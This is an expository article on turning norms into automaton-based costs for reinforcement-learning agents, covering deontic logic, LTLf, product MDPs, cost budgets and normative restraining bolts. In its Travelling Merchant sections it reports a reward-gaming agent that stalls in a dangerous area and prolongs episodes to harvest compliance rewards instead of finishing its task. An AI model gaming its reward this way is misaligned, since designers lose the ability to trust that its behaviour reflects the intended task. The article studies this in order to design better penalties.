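# Obligations, permissions and contrary-to-duty norms as automaton costs in reinforcement learning

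## Norms, Markov decision processes and cost budgets

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and punishments, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. This procedure teaches the agent to respect traffic law, good manners or a ban on felling trees only if breaking them lowers the total. Researchers who want agents to follow such rules therefore need to express them as numbers. One family of methods does this with finite automata, which are small abstract machines with a handful of states. A designer translates each rule into an automaton, runs it alongside the agent, and attaches a cost to each violation.

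These methods draw on deontic logic and the theory of Markov decision processes. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what obligations and permissions are and how they interact. A Markov decision process models the agent's surroundings, and a constrained Markov decision process adds a budget, an upper limit on the cost the agent may accumulate while it pursues its task.

### Norms and safety constraints

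A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to or may behave. An agent can violate a norm, or the norm can serve as an exception to another rule. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives ethical, social and legal examples: one ought to help an injured person, stay in the right-hand lane when not passing, and stop at a red light. A normative system is a set of norms that apply together and may interact.

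In the usual conditional notation, $O(a|b)$ means that $a$ is obligatory when $b$ holds, and a prohibition $F(a|b)$ is an obligation of not-$a$ under the same condition. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) adopts a definition in which a state violates $O(a|b)$ if $b$ is true there and $a$ is not. A permission is weak if nothing forbids the act, and strong if an explicit norm allows it, usually as an exception to a prohibition. Constitutive norms, of the form "X counts as Y in context C", define the terms that other norms use. For instance, a constitutive norm may count cutting wood as deforestation, which another norm forbids.

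Norms resemble the constraints used in safe reinforcement learning, such as "never collide", but those constraints are meant to rule out behaviour altogether, whereas a norm describes ideal behaviour, which the agent may not achieve, and still applies after the agent has broken it. Most norms also apply only under some condition, and one norm can override or trigger another. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two researchers for general readers, gives two driving rules as an example. Drivers should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind is closer than that, they should slow down to open a wider gap in front. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when another obligation has been violated. A controller that treats the 10-metre rule as inviolable does not account for what to do when the gap is already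 too small.

### The labelled Markov decision process

The standard model of the agent's environment is a labelled Markov decision process (labelled MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, Pr, L, R \rangle$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ a set of actions. $Pr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

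The labelling function $L$ maps each state to the atomic facts that are true in it, such as `at_danger` or `has_ore`. Norms refer to these facts, whereas a raw state may be only a pair of coordinates or the pixels of a game screen. Errors in the labels cause errors in the costs. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) assume that the labels are given, and warn that a faulty labelling function would lead to unwarranted punishments and missed violations.

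Whether labels cover actions also affects which norms can be expressed. Neufeld and colleagues (2022) had only state labels, so they had to describe cutting wood as a change from "at a tree" to "at wood". A ban on that change would also have stopped the agent from walking from a tree cell to a neighbouring cell where wood already lay. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) solves this problem by passing the agent's action to the automaton along with the state's label, so that a norm can refer to the action itself.

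A policy $\pi$ determines which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each one. The measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J_R(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 that arrives after ten steps contributes about 35. The agent's aim is to find a policy with the highest possible return. The earlier experiments on norms use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every pair of state and action and corrects the estimates as the agent explores.

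### LTLf and finite automata

Many norms concern a stretch of time, such as "reach the market before sunset" or "never enter the danger zone". Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a language for such conditions. A trace is the sequence of labels that a full episode produces, and an LTLf formula is either true or false of a trace. Formulas combine atomic facts using "not", "and", "or" and temporal operators.

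| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| next | $\circ\varphi$ | there is a following step, and $\varphi$ is true there |
| until | $\varphi\, U\, \psi$ | $\psi$ is true now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that |
| eventually | $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step |
| always | $\Box\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step |

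Ordinary linear temporal logic has the same operators but describes infinite runs. Safety engineers use it widely. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes it as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suited to legal or ethical norms. Researchers therefore write a formula for behaviour that complies with the norm, or for the event of breaking it, rather than for the obligation itself.

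A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) turns such a formula into a step-by-step procedure. It has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$ (here, the possible labels), a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set $F$ of accepting states. For every LTLf formula, there is a DFA that finishes in an accepting state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. The translation is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. However, according to *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the number of temporal operators and how deeply they are nested matter most, and the automaton stays manageable for many norms.

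The prohibition $F(\mathit{at\_danger})$ means "never enter the danger zone". The agent violates it as soon as $\Diamond\,\mathit{at\_danger}$ is true. The automaton for this formula needs only two states, $q_0$ for "no violation so far" and the accepting state $q_1$ for "violation". It moves from $q_0$ to $q_1$ on the first label that contains `at_danger` and then stays in $q_1$. The table shows four steps of an agent's run, with a cost of 1 on the move from $q_0$ to $q_1$.

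| Step | Where the agent is | Label | Automaton before | Automaton after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | path | none | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | 0 |
| 2 | path | none | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | 0 |
| 3 | danger zone | `at_danger` | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | 1 |
| 4 | path | none | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | 0 |

By step 4 the agent is back on the path, but the automaton is still in $q_1$ because nothing later can undo the visit. Without a reset, a second visit would add no cost, so practical versions reset the automaton after each violation.

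### The product MDP

After steps 2 and 4 the agent may stand on the very same cell. If it enters the danger zone next, however, it incurs a cost of 1 in one case and nothing in the other. The cost depends on history, which the Markov assumption excludes. The remedy is the product MDP (some papers say "extended MDP"), whose states pair the environment state with the current state of every norm automaton:

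$$S' = Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_N \times S.$$

When the agent acts, the environment part of the state changes with its original probabilities, and each automaton follows its own transition function. The relevant history is now part of the state, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues carried over an earlier result that a policy that is optimal in the product is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent rewards. The construction also applies outside norms, and *Multi-Objective Task Assignment and Multiagent Planning with Hybrid GPU-CPU Acceleration* (2023) uses it in planning for teams of agents. Its drawback is that the product can be very large, since ten automata with two states each multiply the number of states by 1,024, although many combinations may be unreachable.

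Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* whether giving an agent the automaton's state helps it. They trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards, and gave some of them the automaton's state as an extra input. In nine of twelve combinations of robot and task, these agents committed fewer violations at the end of training than agents without it, and in the other three they committed more. They earned a higher return in seven of the twelve. The automaton in these runs tracked the distance to the nearest hazard in ten levels, which the robots' sensors already supplied, so the result is only weak evidence about norms that depend on memory.

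### Penalties and budgets

At step $t$, the automaton for norm $i$ outputs $c_i(t)$, which is 1 if the agent violates the norm at that step and 0 otherwise. The designer's choice of how to use these values is separate from how the automaton produces them.

One option is to subtract them from the reward. Each norm gets a penalty $p_i$, a weight in the same units as the reward, and the agent maximises

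$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(R(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{i} p_i\, c_i(t)\Big)\Big].$$

This scheme forbids no act outright, so the agent will break a norm whenever doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes.

Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward untouched and cap the total cost. The result is a constrained MDP with one summed cost and one cost budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(t)\Big] \le d.$$

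The weights $w_i$ determine how much each kind of violation adds to the sum. A constrained MDP can also carry several constraints at once, so that every norm has its own cost and its own budget $d_i$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_i(t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Quint and colleagues use this last form, with one automaton per constraint. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets separate bounds, but on the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum.

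Choosing between a single budget, separate budgets and penalties can change which policy the agent selects. Suppose three policies earn the same reward over an episode, without discounting. Policy A breaks norm 1 twice, policy B breaks each of two norms once, and policy C breaks norm 2 twice. A single budget of 2 with equal weights allows all three. Separate budgets of 1 per norm allow only B. Penalties of 10 per violation of norm 1 and 30 per violation of norm 2 reduce the total for A by 20, B by 40 and C by 60, so the agent selects A.

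Budgets and penalties are nevertheless close relatives. A common way to solve a constrained MDP is Lagrangian relaxation, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents in its usual form. With $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected discounted cost, it replaces the constrained problem by

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

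The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the expected cost exceeds the budget and lowers it while the expected cost is below the budget. For any fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

*SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, uses the per-step quantity $r - \lambda c$. If $c$ is a weighted sum of the norms' costs, the penalty on norm $i$ is $\lambda w_i$, so the designer's weights fix the ratios between penalties in advance. With separate budgets, each norm has its own multiplier, and the ratios can adjust during training.

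*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on Slater's condition, under which the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. The condition requires some policy that stays strictly below the budget. Violation costs are never negative, so no policy can do this when the budget is zero, which is the obvious budget for "never do this". This guarantee therefore does not cover such a norm. Quint and colleagues handle a limit of zero without a multiplier. Before the agent acts, their program runs the automaton one step ahead and, if the chosen action would lead to a violating state, substitutes the agent's next best choice.

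A budget of this kind also limits an expectation, which is an average over many runs. A budget of 0.1 violations per episode allows a policy that breaks the norm once in every tenth episode, or one that breaks it ten times in every hundredth episode. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about individual requests to an agent, and mentions alternative methods that bound the probability of an undesirable event.

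The main papers on learning norms use penalties, not budgets. This work began with *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), in which De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for satisfying LTLf formulas. Normative restraining bolts, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced in 2024, instead subtract a penalty for each violation. The same researchers found the penalties by trial and error in 2024 and computed them with an algorithm in 2025, while Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) search for them by sampling. In Makarova and Abbas's *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the agent instead maximises utility subject to a constraint, but that constraint is a formula of deontic logic, not a limit on accumulated cost.

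Quint and colleagues combine automata with constrained MDPs, but their constraints are plain prohibitions, such as a ban on jittering left and right, with no exceptions or contrary-to-duty obligations. In Safety Gym they put all safety requirements into a single constraint with a limit of 25, and in their Atari games they used fixed penalties. None of these experiments tests a normative system under a budget, so claims about how one would perform have to be derived from the formulas.

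### The Travelling Merchant

Much of the evidence on normative restraining bolts comes from one small game, the Travelling Merchant. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni devised it for their 2022 paper, and later papers revised it. The agent is a merchant who starts at home on one side of a grid and heads for a market on the other. Some cells contain trees, which yield wood, and others contain rocks, which yield ore. The merchant collects wood or ore with the action *extract*. In the 2022 version, it then had to pick the material up with a separate action. After leaving a cell, the merchant cannot return to it on the next move.

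Certain cells are dangerous areas, where bandits attack. The merchant can then *fight*, *unload* or try to *escape*. Fighting ends the attack, and so does unloading, in which the merchant negotiates with the bandits by giving up its inventory. An escape fails with some probability, which the researchers set to 1 for simplicity, so trying to escape only leaves the merchant under attack.

The merchant earns reward for gathering resources and for unloading items at the market, and is punished for unloading anywhere else. In a miniature version in the 2024 paper, an extraction earns 50 points and each item unloaded at the market earns 100. A merchant that keeps trying to escape reaches its maximum damage after 15 attempts and loses 50 points. The labels record the type of cell, whether an attack is under way (`attack`), whether the sun has set (`sundown`), and what the merchant is carrying.

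With no norms in force, the merchant agent learns to take the route with the most resources and to fight its way through the dangerous areas. Every route to the market passes through one dangerous area. The merchant can avoid a second one further on, but the detour has fewer resources.

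## Obligations and prohibitions as violation detectors

Without norms, the merchant fells trees because wood earns points. To stop this with the prohibition $F(\mathit{extract}|\mathit{at\_tree})$, a designer has to write the norm as a temporal formula and compile it into an automaton. Researchers have argued over whether any such formula can express the norm. The dispute matters in practice because it clarifies what the automaton's acceptance means, and attaching a reward to the wrong formula can lead the agent to waste time instead of obeying.

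### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that temporal logic might be unsuitable for real-life norms. His paper, which also appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on artificial intelligence and law, uses a fictional Privacy Act based on Australian legislation. The Act has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
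2. Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before looking at it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are free to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, and later destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the offence of collecting it, but does not mean the company ever had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed, though he did not present this as a proper validation.

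In the translation of the Act, $C$ stands for a court order, $A$ for collecting personal information, $B$ for destroying it and $D$ for collecting medical information. A prohibition on $A$ has to hold at every moment, which suggests $\Box\neg A$. Deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. If $\Box\neg A$ means "$A$ is forbidden", then "$A$ is permitted" becomes $\neg\Box\neg A$, which is equivalent to $\Diamond A$, "$A$ eventually happens". Governatori also wrote the exceptions into the conditions of the rules and introduced an operator $\otimes$ for violations that a later act compensates for. The formula $\neg A \otimes B$ is true if $A$ never happens, or if $A$ happens and $B$ happens at the same time or later. All four of the resulting formulas are true of the company's conduct.

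| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true here |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg C \rightarrow (\neg A \otimes B)$ | Without a court order, collecting personal information is a violation, which destroying it makes good | The company destroys the information after collecting it |
| $C \rightarrow \Diamond A$ | A court order permits collecting personal information | There is no court order |
| $\Box\neg A \rightarrow \Box\neg D$ | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | The company does collect personal information, so the condition is false |
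| $\Diamond A \rightarrow \Diamond D$ | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | The company collects both |

A program that checks conduct against these formulas would therefore pass the company as compliant.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation is at fault, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Under the second formula, a company that obtains a court order and then never collects anything has broken the law. The third formula places no limit on $D$ once $A$ has happened. The same researchers repeated the reply in a survey of norms in multi-agent systems, published in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018).

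Their alternative does not translate the Act section by section. It sorts whole runs into three classes, with one formula for each (the first is slightly simplified here):

$$\text{fully compliant:}\quad \Box\big(C \lor (\neg A \land \neg D)\big)$$

$$\text{weakly compliant:}\quad \Diamond(\neg C \land A) \,\land\, \Box\big((\neg C \land A) \rightarrow \Diamond B\big) \,\land\, \Box(\neg C \rightarrow \neg D)$$

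$$\text{violating:}\quad \Diamond\big(\neg C \land (D \lor (A \land \neg\Diamond B))\big)$$

Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three. The company's run counts as violating because $D$ is true and $C$ is false at one moment. Alechina and colleagues kept Governatori's simplifications to make comparison easy. They would have preferred to write the defence as "not read until destroyed" and noted that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction.

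Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He conceded that his example refutes only one formalisation, not temporal logic itself, and that one could list a system's lawful paths and derive formulas from them. He considered this useless because people would have to work out beforehand which norms apply when, and because a system checked against formulas derived from its own lawful paths will always pass.

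The complaint about checking does not apply to the three formulas above. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the Act, not from a particular system's runs, so a system can fail the check. The complaint about prior reasoning still applies, because no single section of the Act states that collecting medical information without a court order is a violation, and a person has to infer this from sections 1 and 3. If a legislature amended section 1 to accept the subject's consent as an alternative to a court order, somebody would have to repeat the inference and rewrite all three formulas. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni later automated part of this work by generating formulas from rules in a defeasible deontic logic.

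Governatori added that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic as well as in temporal logic. He traced it to how many logics define permission: something is permitted if it is true in at least one legal state. A state in which someone has compensated for a violation still counts as legal, so the violation itself counts as permitted under this definition.

### The 2022 impossibility theorem

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) concludes that Governatori means something different by representing a norm than Alechina and colleagues do. Governatori wants to write norms as rules, which Neufeld calls explicit representation. Alechina and colleagues describe the behaviour that the rules allow, which Neufeld calls implicit representation. An explicit representation would be a temporal logic operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that" in deontic logic.

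In their 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues set out to prove that no such operator exists. They make three assumptions:

- Linear temporal logic has an operator $\mathsf{Ob}(a,b)$ that directly represents "$a$ is obligatory when $b$ holds".
- A trace complies with $O(a|b)$ exactly when $\mathsf{Ob}(a,b)$ is true of that trace.
- In the environment in question, at least one trace complies with at least one obligation.

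The last assumption is very weak, since there would be little point in imposing obligations on an agent that could not comply with any of them. The theorem is that the three assumptions cannot all be true.

1. Take an obligation $O(a|b)$ and a trace $\sigma$ that complies with it.
2. Because compliance and truth coincide, $\mathsf{Ob}(a,b)$ is true of $\sigma$.
3. Since $\mathsf{Ob}(a,b)$ represents "$a$ is obligatory when $b$ holds", its negation must represent "$a$ is not obligatory when $b$ holds".
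4. This negation is a permission to leave $a$ undone. Nobody can violate a permission, so $\sigma$ complies with it.
5. Therefore $\neg\mathsf{Ob}(a,b)$ is also true of $\sigma$.
6. A formula and its negation are now both true of the same trace, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that an obligation of the form $O(a|b)$ is true exactly when it is complied with. The move from "complied with" in step 4 to "true" in step 5 extends this assumption to the negation of an obligation, and without that extension there is no contradiction. The formula $\Box(b \rightarrow a)$ is true of exactly the traces that comply with $O(a|b)$. Its negation is false of those traces, as it should be, because the negation means that a violation occurs, not that $a$ is optional.

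Given the further assumption, the contradiction has little to do with time. Every trace complies with a permission and some trace complies with the obligation, so the same difficulty arises in any language where a formula and its negation cannot both be true. The theorem is better evidence that compliance behaves differently from truth than that temporal operators have a special weakness. Neufeld and colleagues themselves remark after the proof that a trace can comply with both an obligation and the permission that contradicts it. They respond by giving up on an obligation operator and keeping the link between formulas and compliant traces.

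A simpler example also casts doubt on whether a formula about traces can state a norm. A driver who stops at every red light produces the same trace in a country that requires it and in a country with no traffic code. The formula $\Box(\mathit{red\_light} \rightarrow \mathit{stop})$ is true of that trace in both countries, so its truth does not show whether the obligation exists. Neufeld reports a related objection from other researchers to reading "$p$ is obligatory" as $\Box p$. An obligation and its violation would then give the contradiction $\Box p \land \neg p$, from which every statement follows, including that an agent who has broken one rule may do anything.

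### Compliance and violation specifications

The implicit representation avoids these objections because it relies on a weaker claim. A compliance specification is a formula that is true of a trace exactly when the trace does not violate the norm or, for a normative system, any of its norms. A single obligation $O(a|b)$ has the compliance specification $\Box(b \rightarrow a)$. Neufeld does not claim that every normative system has a compliance specification, since linear temporal logic cannot describe every set of traces.

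Negating a compliance specification gives a violation specification, which becomes true when the agent breaks the norm:

$$\neg\Box(b \rightarrow a) \;\equiv\; \Diamond\neg(b \rightarrow a) \;\equiv\; \Diamond(b \land \neg a).$$

| Norm | Compliance specification | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| $O(\mathit{stop}\mid\mathit{red\_light})$ | $\Box(\mathit{red\_light} \rightarrow \mathit{stop})$ | $\Diamond(\mathit{red\_light} \land \neg\mathit{stop})$ |
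| $F(\mathit{extract}\mid\mathit{at\_tree})$ | $\Box(\mathit{at\_tree} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{extract})$ | $\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract})$ |
| $F(\mathit{at\_danger})$ | $\Box\neg\mathit{at\_danger}$ | $\Diamond\mathit{at\_danger}$ |

The two kinds of formula are equally informative about a finished trace, but they differ while the agent is still acting. The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics describes monitoring norms with three verdicts. A partial run violates a norm if no continuation would satisfy the norm, satisfies it if every continuation would, and is inconclusive otherwise. A driver who runs a red light has violated $\Box(\mathit{red\_light} \rightarrow \mathit{stop})$ at that moment, whatever happens next. A driver who has stopped at every red light so far might still run the next one, so the verdict stays inconclusive until the journey ends. Throughout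 such a journey, however, an automaton for the compliance specification is in an accepting state, because the trace would satisfy the formula if it ended at any point. An agent rewarded for being in an accepting state is therefore rewarded repeatedly while the verdict is still inconclusive.

### Anderson's reduction

Logicians had described norms through their violations long before anyone applied the idea to learning agents. In a paper of 1958, Alan Ross Anderson reduced deontic logic to the logic of necessity and possibility by adding a sanction. Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, gives the definition in plain terms: doing a forbidden act entails the sanction, and so does omitting an obligatory one. With $S$ for the sanction,

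$$O\,a \;:=\; \text{necessarily}\,(\neg a \rightarrow S).$$

Taken literally, the definition is implausible, because many people break the law and escape punishment. Anderson's later system fits such cases better. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst, 2008) reports that in 1967 Anderson defined $O\,a$ as $\neg a \rightarrow V$, where $V$ stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing" and the arrow is a conditional whose first part must be relevant to its second. Failing to do $a$ is then a violation whether or not anyone punishes it. *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst, 2006) uses "the good thing", $e$, instead of the violation and defines $O\,a$ as $e \Rightarrow a$, so an obligatory act is one that the good thing requires.

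Software for multi-agent systems often defines violations separately from sanctions. In an example from the survey by Alechina and colleagues, a library has one rule that a late book counts as violation 1 and another that violation 1 leads to a fine, so it can change the fine without redefining lateness. Similarly, a norm automaton detects the violation, and the designer separately attaches a penalty to it. The program applies that penalty every time the automaton detects a violation. Anderson's assumption that a sanction always follows a violation is unrealistic for human law, but it therefore holds by construction for the learning agent, provided the labels are correct. Unlike Anderson's sanction, the penalty has a size.

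Other researchers have continued to build explicit operators out of violations. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an act as forbidden under a norm if doing it leads to a violation of that norm in every possible next step. Under the corresponding definition of an obligation with a deadline, an obligation to do two things by a deadline does not split into an obligation to do each, and the framework cannot hold two obligations with different deadlines at once. A designer who writes a separate formula for each norm does not need a general operator, and so does not have to solve these problems first.

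### The original restraining bolt

De Giacomo and colleagues named their method after a device in the *Star Wars* films that limits what a droid can do. The agent and the authority that restrains it observe different features of the same world. For example, the state of a robot that serves drinks at a party contains the locations of the drinks and the guests. The authority wants the robot to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. Checking this requires the guests' ages and a record of what each has received, which the robot's state does not contain.

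The restraining bolt is a separate module that has access to these facts. It consists of a set of possible labels and a list of pairs $(\varphi_i, r_i)$, each of which joins an LTLf formula to a reward. The module runs an automaton for each formula and passes the automaton's current state to the agent, but not the facts themselves. The agent can then learn to act differently before and after a guest has had a drink without ever receiving the guest's age. The designer needs no model of how the world works and only has to know the rough size of the agent's other rewards. In the product MDP, the agent's extra reward for a step is

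$$\sum_{i\,:\,q_i' \in F_i} r_i,$$

where $q_i'$ is the state of automaton $i$ after the step and $F_i$ is its set of accepting states.

Applied to conditional norms, this rule rewards the agent even when the norm's condition never arises. The compliance specification $\Box(b \rightarrow a)$ is true of any trace on which $b$ never occurs, and Neufeld and colleagues (2024) show that the automaton is in an accepting state at every step of such a trace. A merchant that never goes near a tree therefore receives the reward for not cutting trees at every step, and receives more of it on a longer journey. In their experiments, the agent prolonged its runs and got stuck in cycles.

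### The three-policy example

Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with the miniature Travelling Merchant, in which an extraction earns 50 points and a sale 100. The map has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The bolt contains the compliance specification $\Box(\mathit{at\_tree} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{extract})$ with a reward of $r$. Starting from the dangerous area, the merchant chooses among three policies:

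- **Obey.** It fights its way out, extracts ore from the rock, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore.
- **Cut.** It fights its way out, extracts both ore and wood, and sells both.
- **Stall.** It stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape until it incurs the 50-point loss after 15 attempts.

The discounted values of the three policies are

$$V_{\text{obey}} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i,$$

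$$V_{\text{cut}} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} + r\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i - r\gamma^4,$$

$$V_{\text{stall}} = r\sum_{i=0}^{14}\gamma^i - 50\gamma^{15}.$$

The merchant prefers obeying to cutting if $V_{\text{obey}} - V_{\text{cut}} = r\gamma^4 - 50\gamma^4 - 100\gamma^{10}$ is positive. Dividing by $\gamma^4$ gives

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward must exceed 103.14. For the merchant to prefer obeying to stalling, the value of the task has to outweigh the five additional payments that stalling brings:

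$$r < \frac{50 + 100\gamma^8 + 50\gamma^{13}}{\gamma^8\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 59.99, and no reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. The merchant does best by cutting wood if the reward is below about 73.6 and by stalling if it is higher.

Now suppose the designer pays nothing for compliance and subtracts a penalty $p$ when the merchant extracts wood. The task rewards stay the same, and only the cutting policy incurs the penalty, at step 4:

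$$V_{\text{obey}} = 50\gamma^2 + 100\gamma^{10} \approx 75.4,$$

$$V_{\text{cut}} = 50\gamma^2 + 50\gamma^4 + 200\gamma^{10} - p\gamma^4 \approx 143.0 - 0.656\,p,$$

$$V_{\text{stall}} = -50\gamma^{15} \approx -10.3.$$

Obeying beats stalling at any penalty. It beats cutting if $p > 50 + 100\gamma^6$. This threshold is again 103.14, and there is no upper limit on the penalty. The table compares the two schemes, with the best policy in each column in bold.

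| Policy | Reward $r = 50$ | Reward $r = 110$ | Penalty $p = 50$ | Penalty $p = 110$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 401.0 | 791.8 | 75.4 | **75.4** |
| Cut | **435.9** | 787.3 | **110.2** | 70.9 |
| Stall | 386.8 | **863.2** | −10.3 | −10.3 |

The lower limit is the same in both schemes for a simple reason. With $c(t)$ for the norm's violation cost at step $t$ and $T$ for the number of steps in the episode, the rewards for compliance add up to

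$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r\,(1 - c(t)) \;=\; r\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t \;-\; r\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c(t).$$

The last term is a penalty of $r$ per violation. The other term depends only on the episode's length. If all episodes had the same length, it would add the same amount to every policy, and the two schemes would rank policies identically. In the example, it adds $6.51r$ for a merchant that finishes in ten steps and $7.94r$ for one that stalls and takes fifteen.

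A smaller discount factor would also help, since it makes the later rewards worth less. With $\gamma = 0.8$, any reward between about 76.2 and 123.3 makes the merchant obey. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned $\gamma$ for the main task. Lowering it to 0.8 would cut the present value of a sale ten steps away by more than two-thirds.

The published figures also depend on the assumption that payments resume after a violation, because the formula for $V_{\text{cut}}$ removes only the payment at step 4 and restores payments from step 5. Under the plain automaton for $\Box(\mathit{at\_tree} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{extract})$, one extraction would violate the norm for good, and the merchant would lose every later payment as well. The lower limit would then fall from 103.14 to about 22.0, while the upper limit, which comes from stalling, would stay at 59.99.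 Any reward between these limits would make the merchant obey. The example therefore shows that no reward works when payments resume after a violation, but it does not show that every version of the original bolt fails on this map.

De Giacomo and colleagues also provide a label, `Done`, that is true when an episode has ended, so a designer can apply a single penalty at the end. Stalling then only postpones the penalty. However, the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, so once the merchant has cut one tree, cutting more adds no further penalty.

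### The normative restraining bolt

Neufeld and colleagues drew on Anderson's approach to turn the restraining bolt around. A normative restraining bolt is a pair

$$\Psi = \langle L, \{(\psi_i, -p_i)\}_{i=1}^{N} \rangle,$$

where $L$ is the labelling function, each $\psi_i$ is a violation specification and each $p_i$ is a positive penalty. For the ban on cutting wood, it contains the single pair $(\Diamond(\mathit{at\_tree} \land \mathit{extract}),\, -p)$. In the product MDP, the agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

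$$R'(q_1, \dots, q_N, s, a) \;=\; R(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{i\,:\,\delta_i(q_i,\, L(s) \cup \{a\}) \in F_i} p_i.$$

At each step, the program gives the current label and the chosen action to every automaton, looks up the automaton's next state, and subtracts $p_i$ from the reward if that state is accepting. Because the program can store each automaton as a table, the agent can train without running a theorem prover at every step. After each violation, the program resets the automaton, since it would otherwise subtract $p_i$ at every later step.

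A conditional norm now has no effect on the agent's total if its condition never arises. A merchant that never comes to a tree receives no reward or penalty from the ban on cutting wood, and gains nothing by taking a longer journey.

Penalties can still make stalling the better choice. In the miniature example without rewards for compliance, obeying is worth about 85.7 points more than stalling. If the only way to the market involved a violation with a discounted penalty above that amount, the merchant would do better to stay where it was. The designer may want this, if the norm matters more than the errand, or may have set the penalty too high. The agent's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which.

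### Actions in the labels

The input $L(s) \cup \{a\}$ in the formula above also departs from the original bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues give the automaton only facts about the state the agent has reached. The input here includes the action $a$ as well, because many norms concern what the agent does rather than the state it reaches.

Neufeld and colleagues (2022) describe two opposite errors that arise when labels cover only states. Under the obligation $O(\mathit{stop}|\mathit{red\_light})$, a state labeled `red_light` looks like a violation because the label doesn't show that the car is stopping, so a driver who brakes correctly would be penalized. Under the prohibition $F(\mathit{drink}|\mathit{driving})$, a state labeled `driving` looks harmless, so a driver who drinks in that state would not be penalized.

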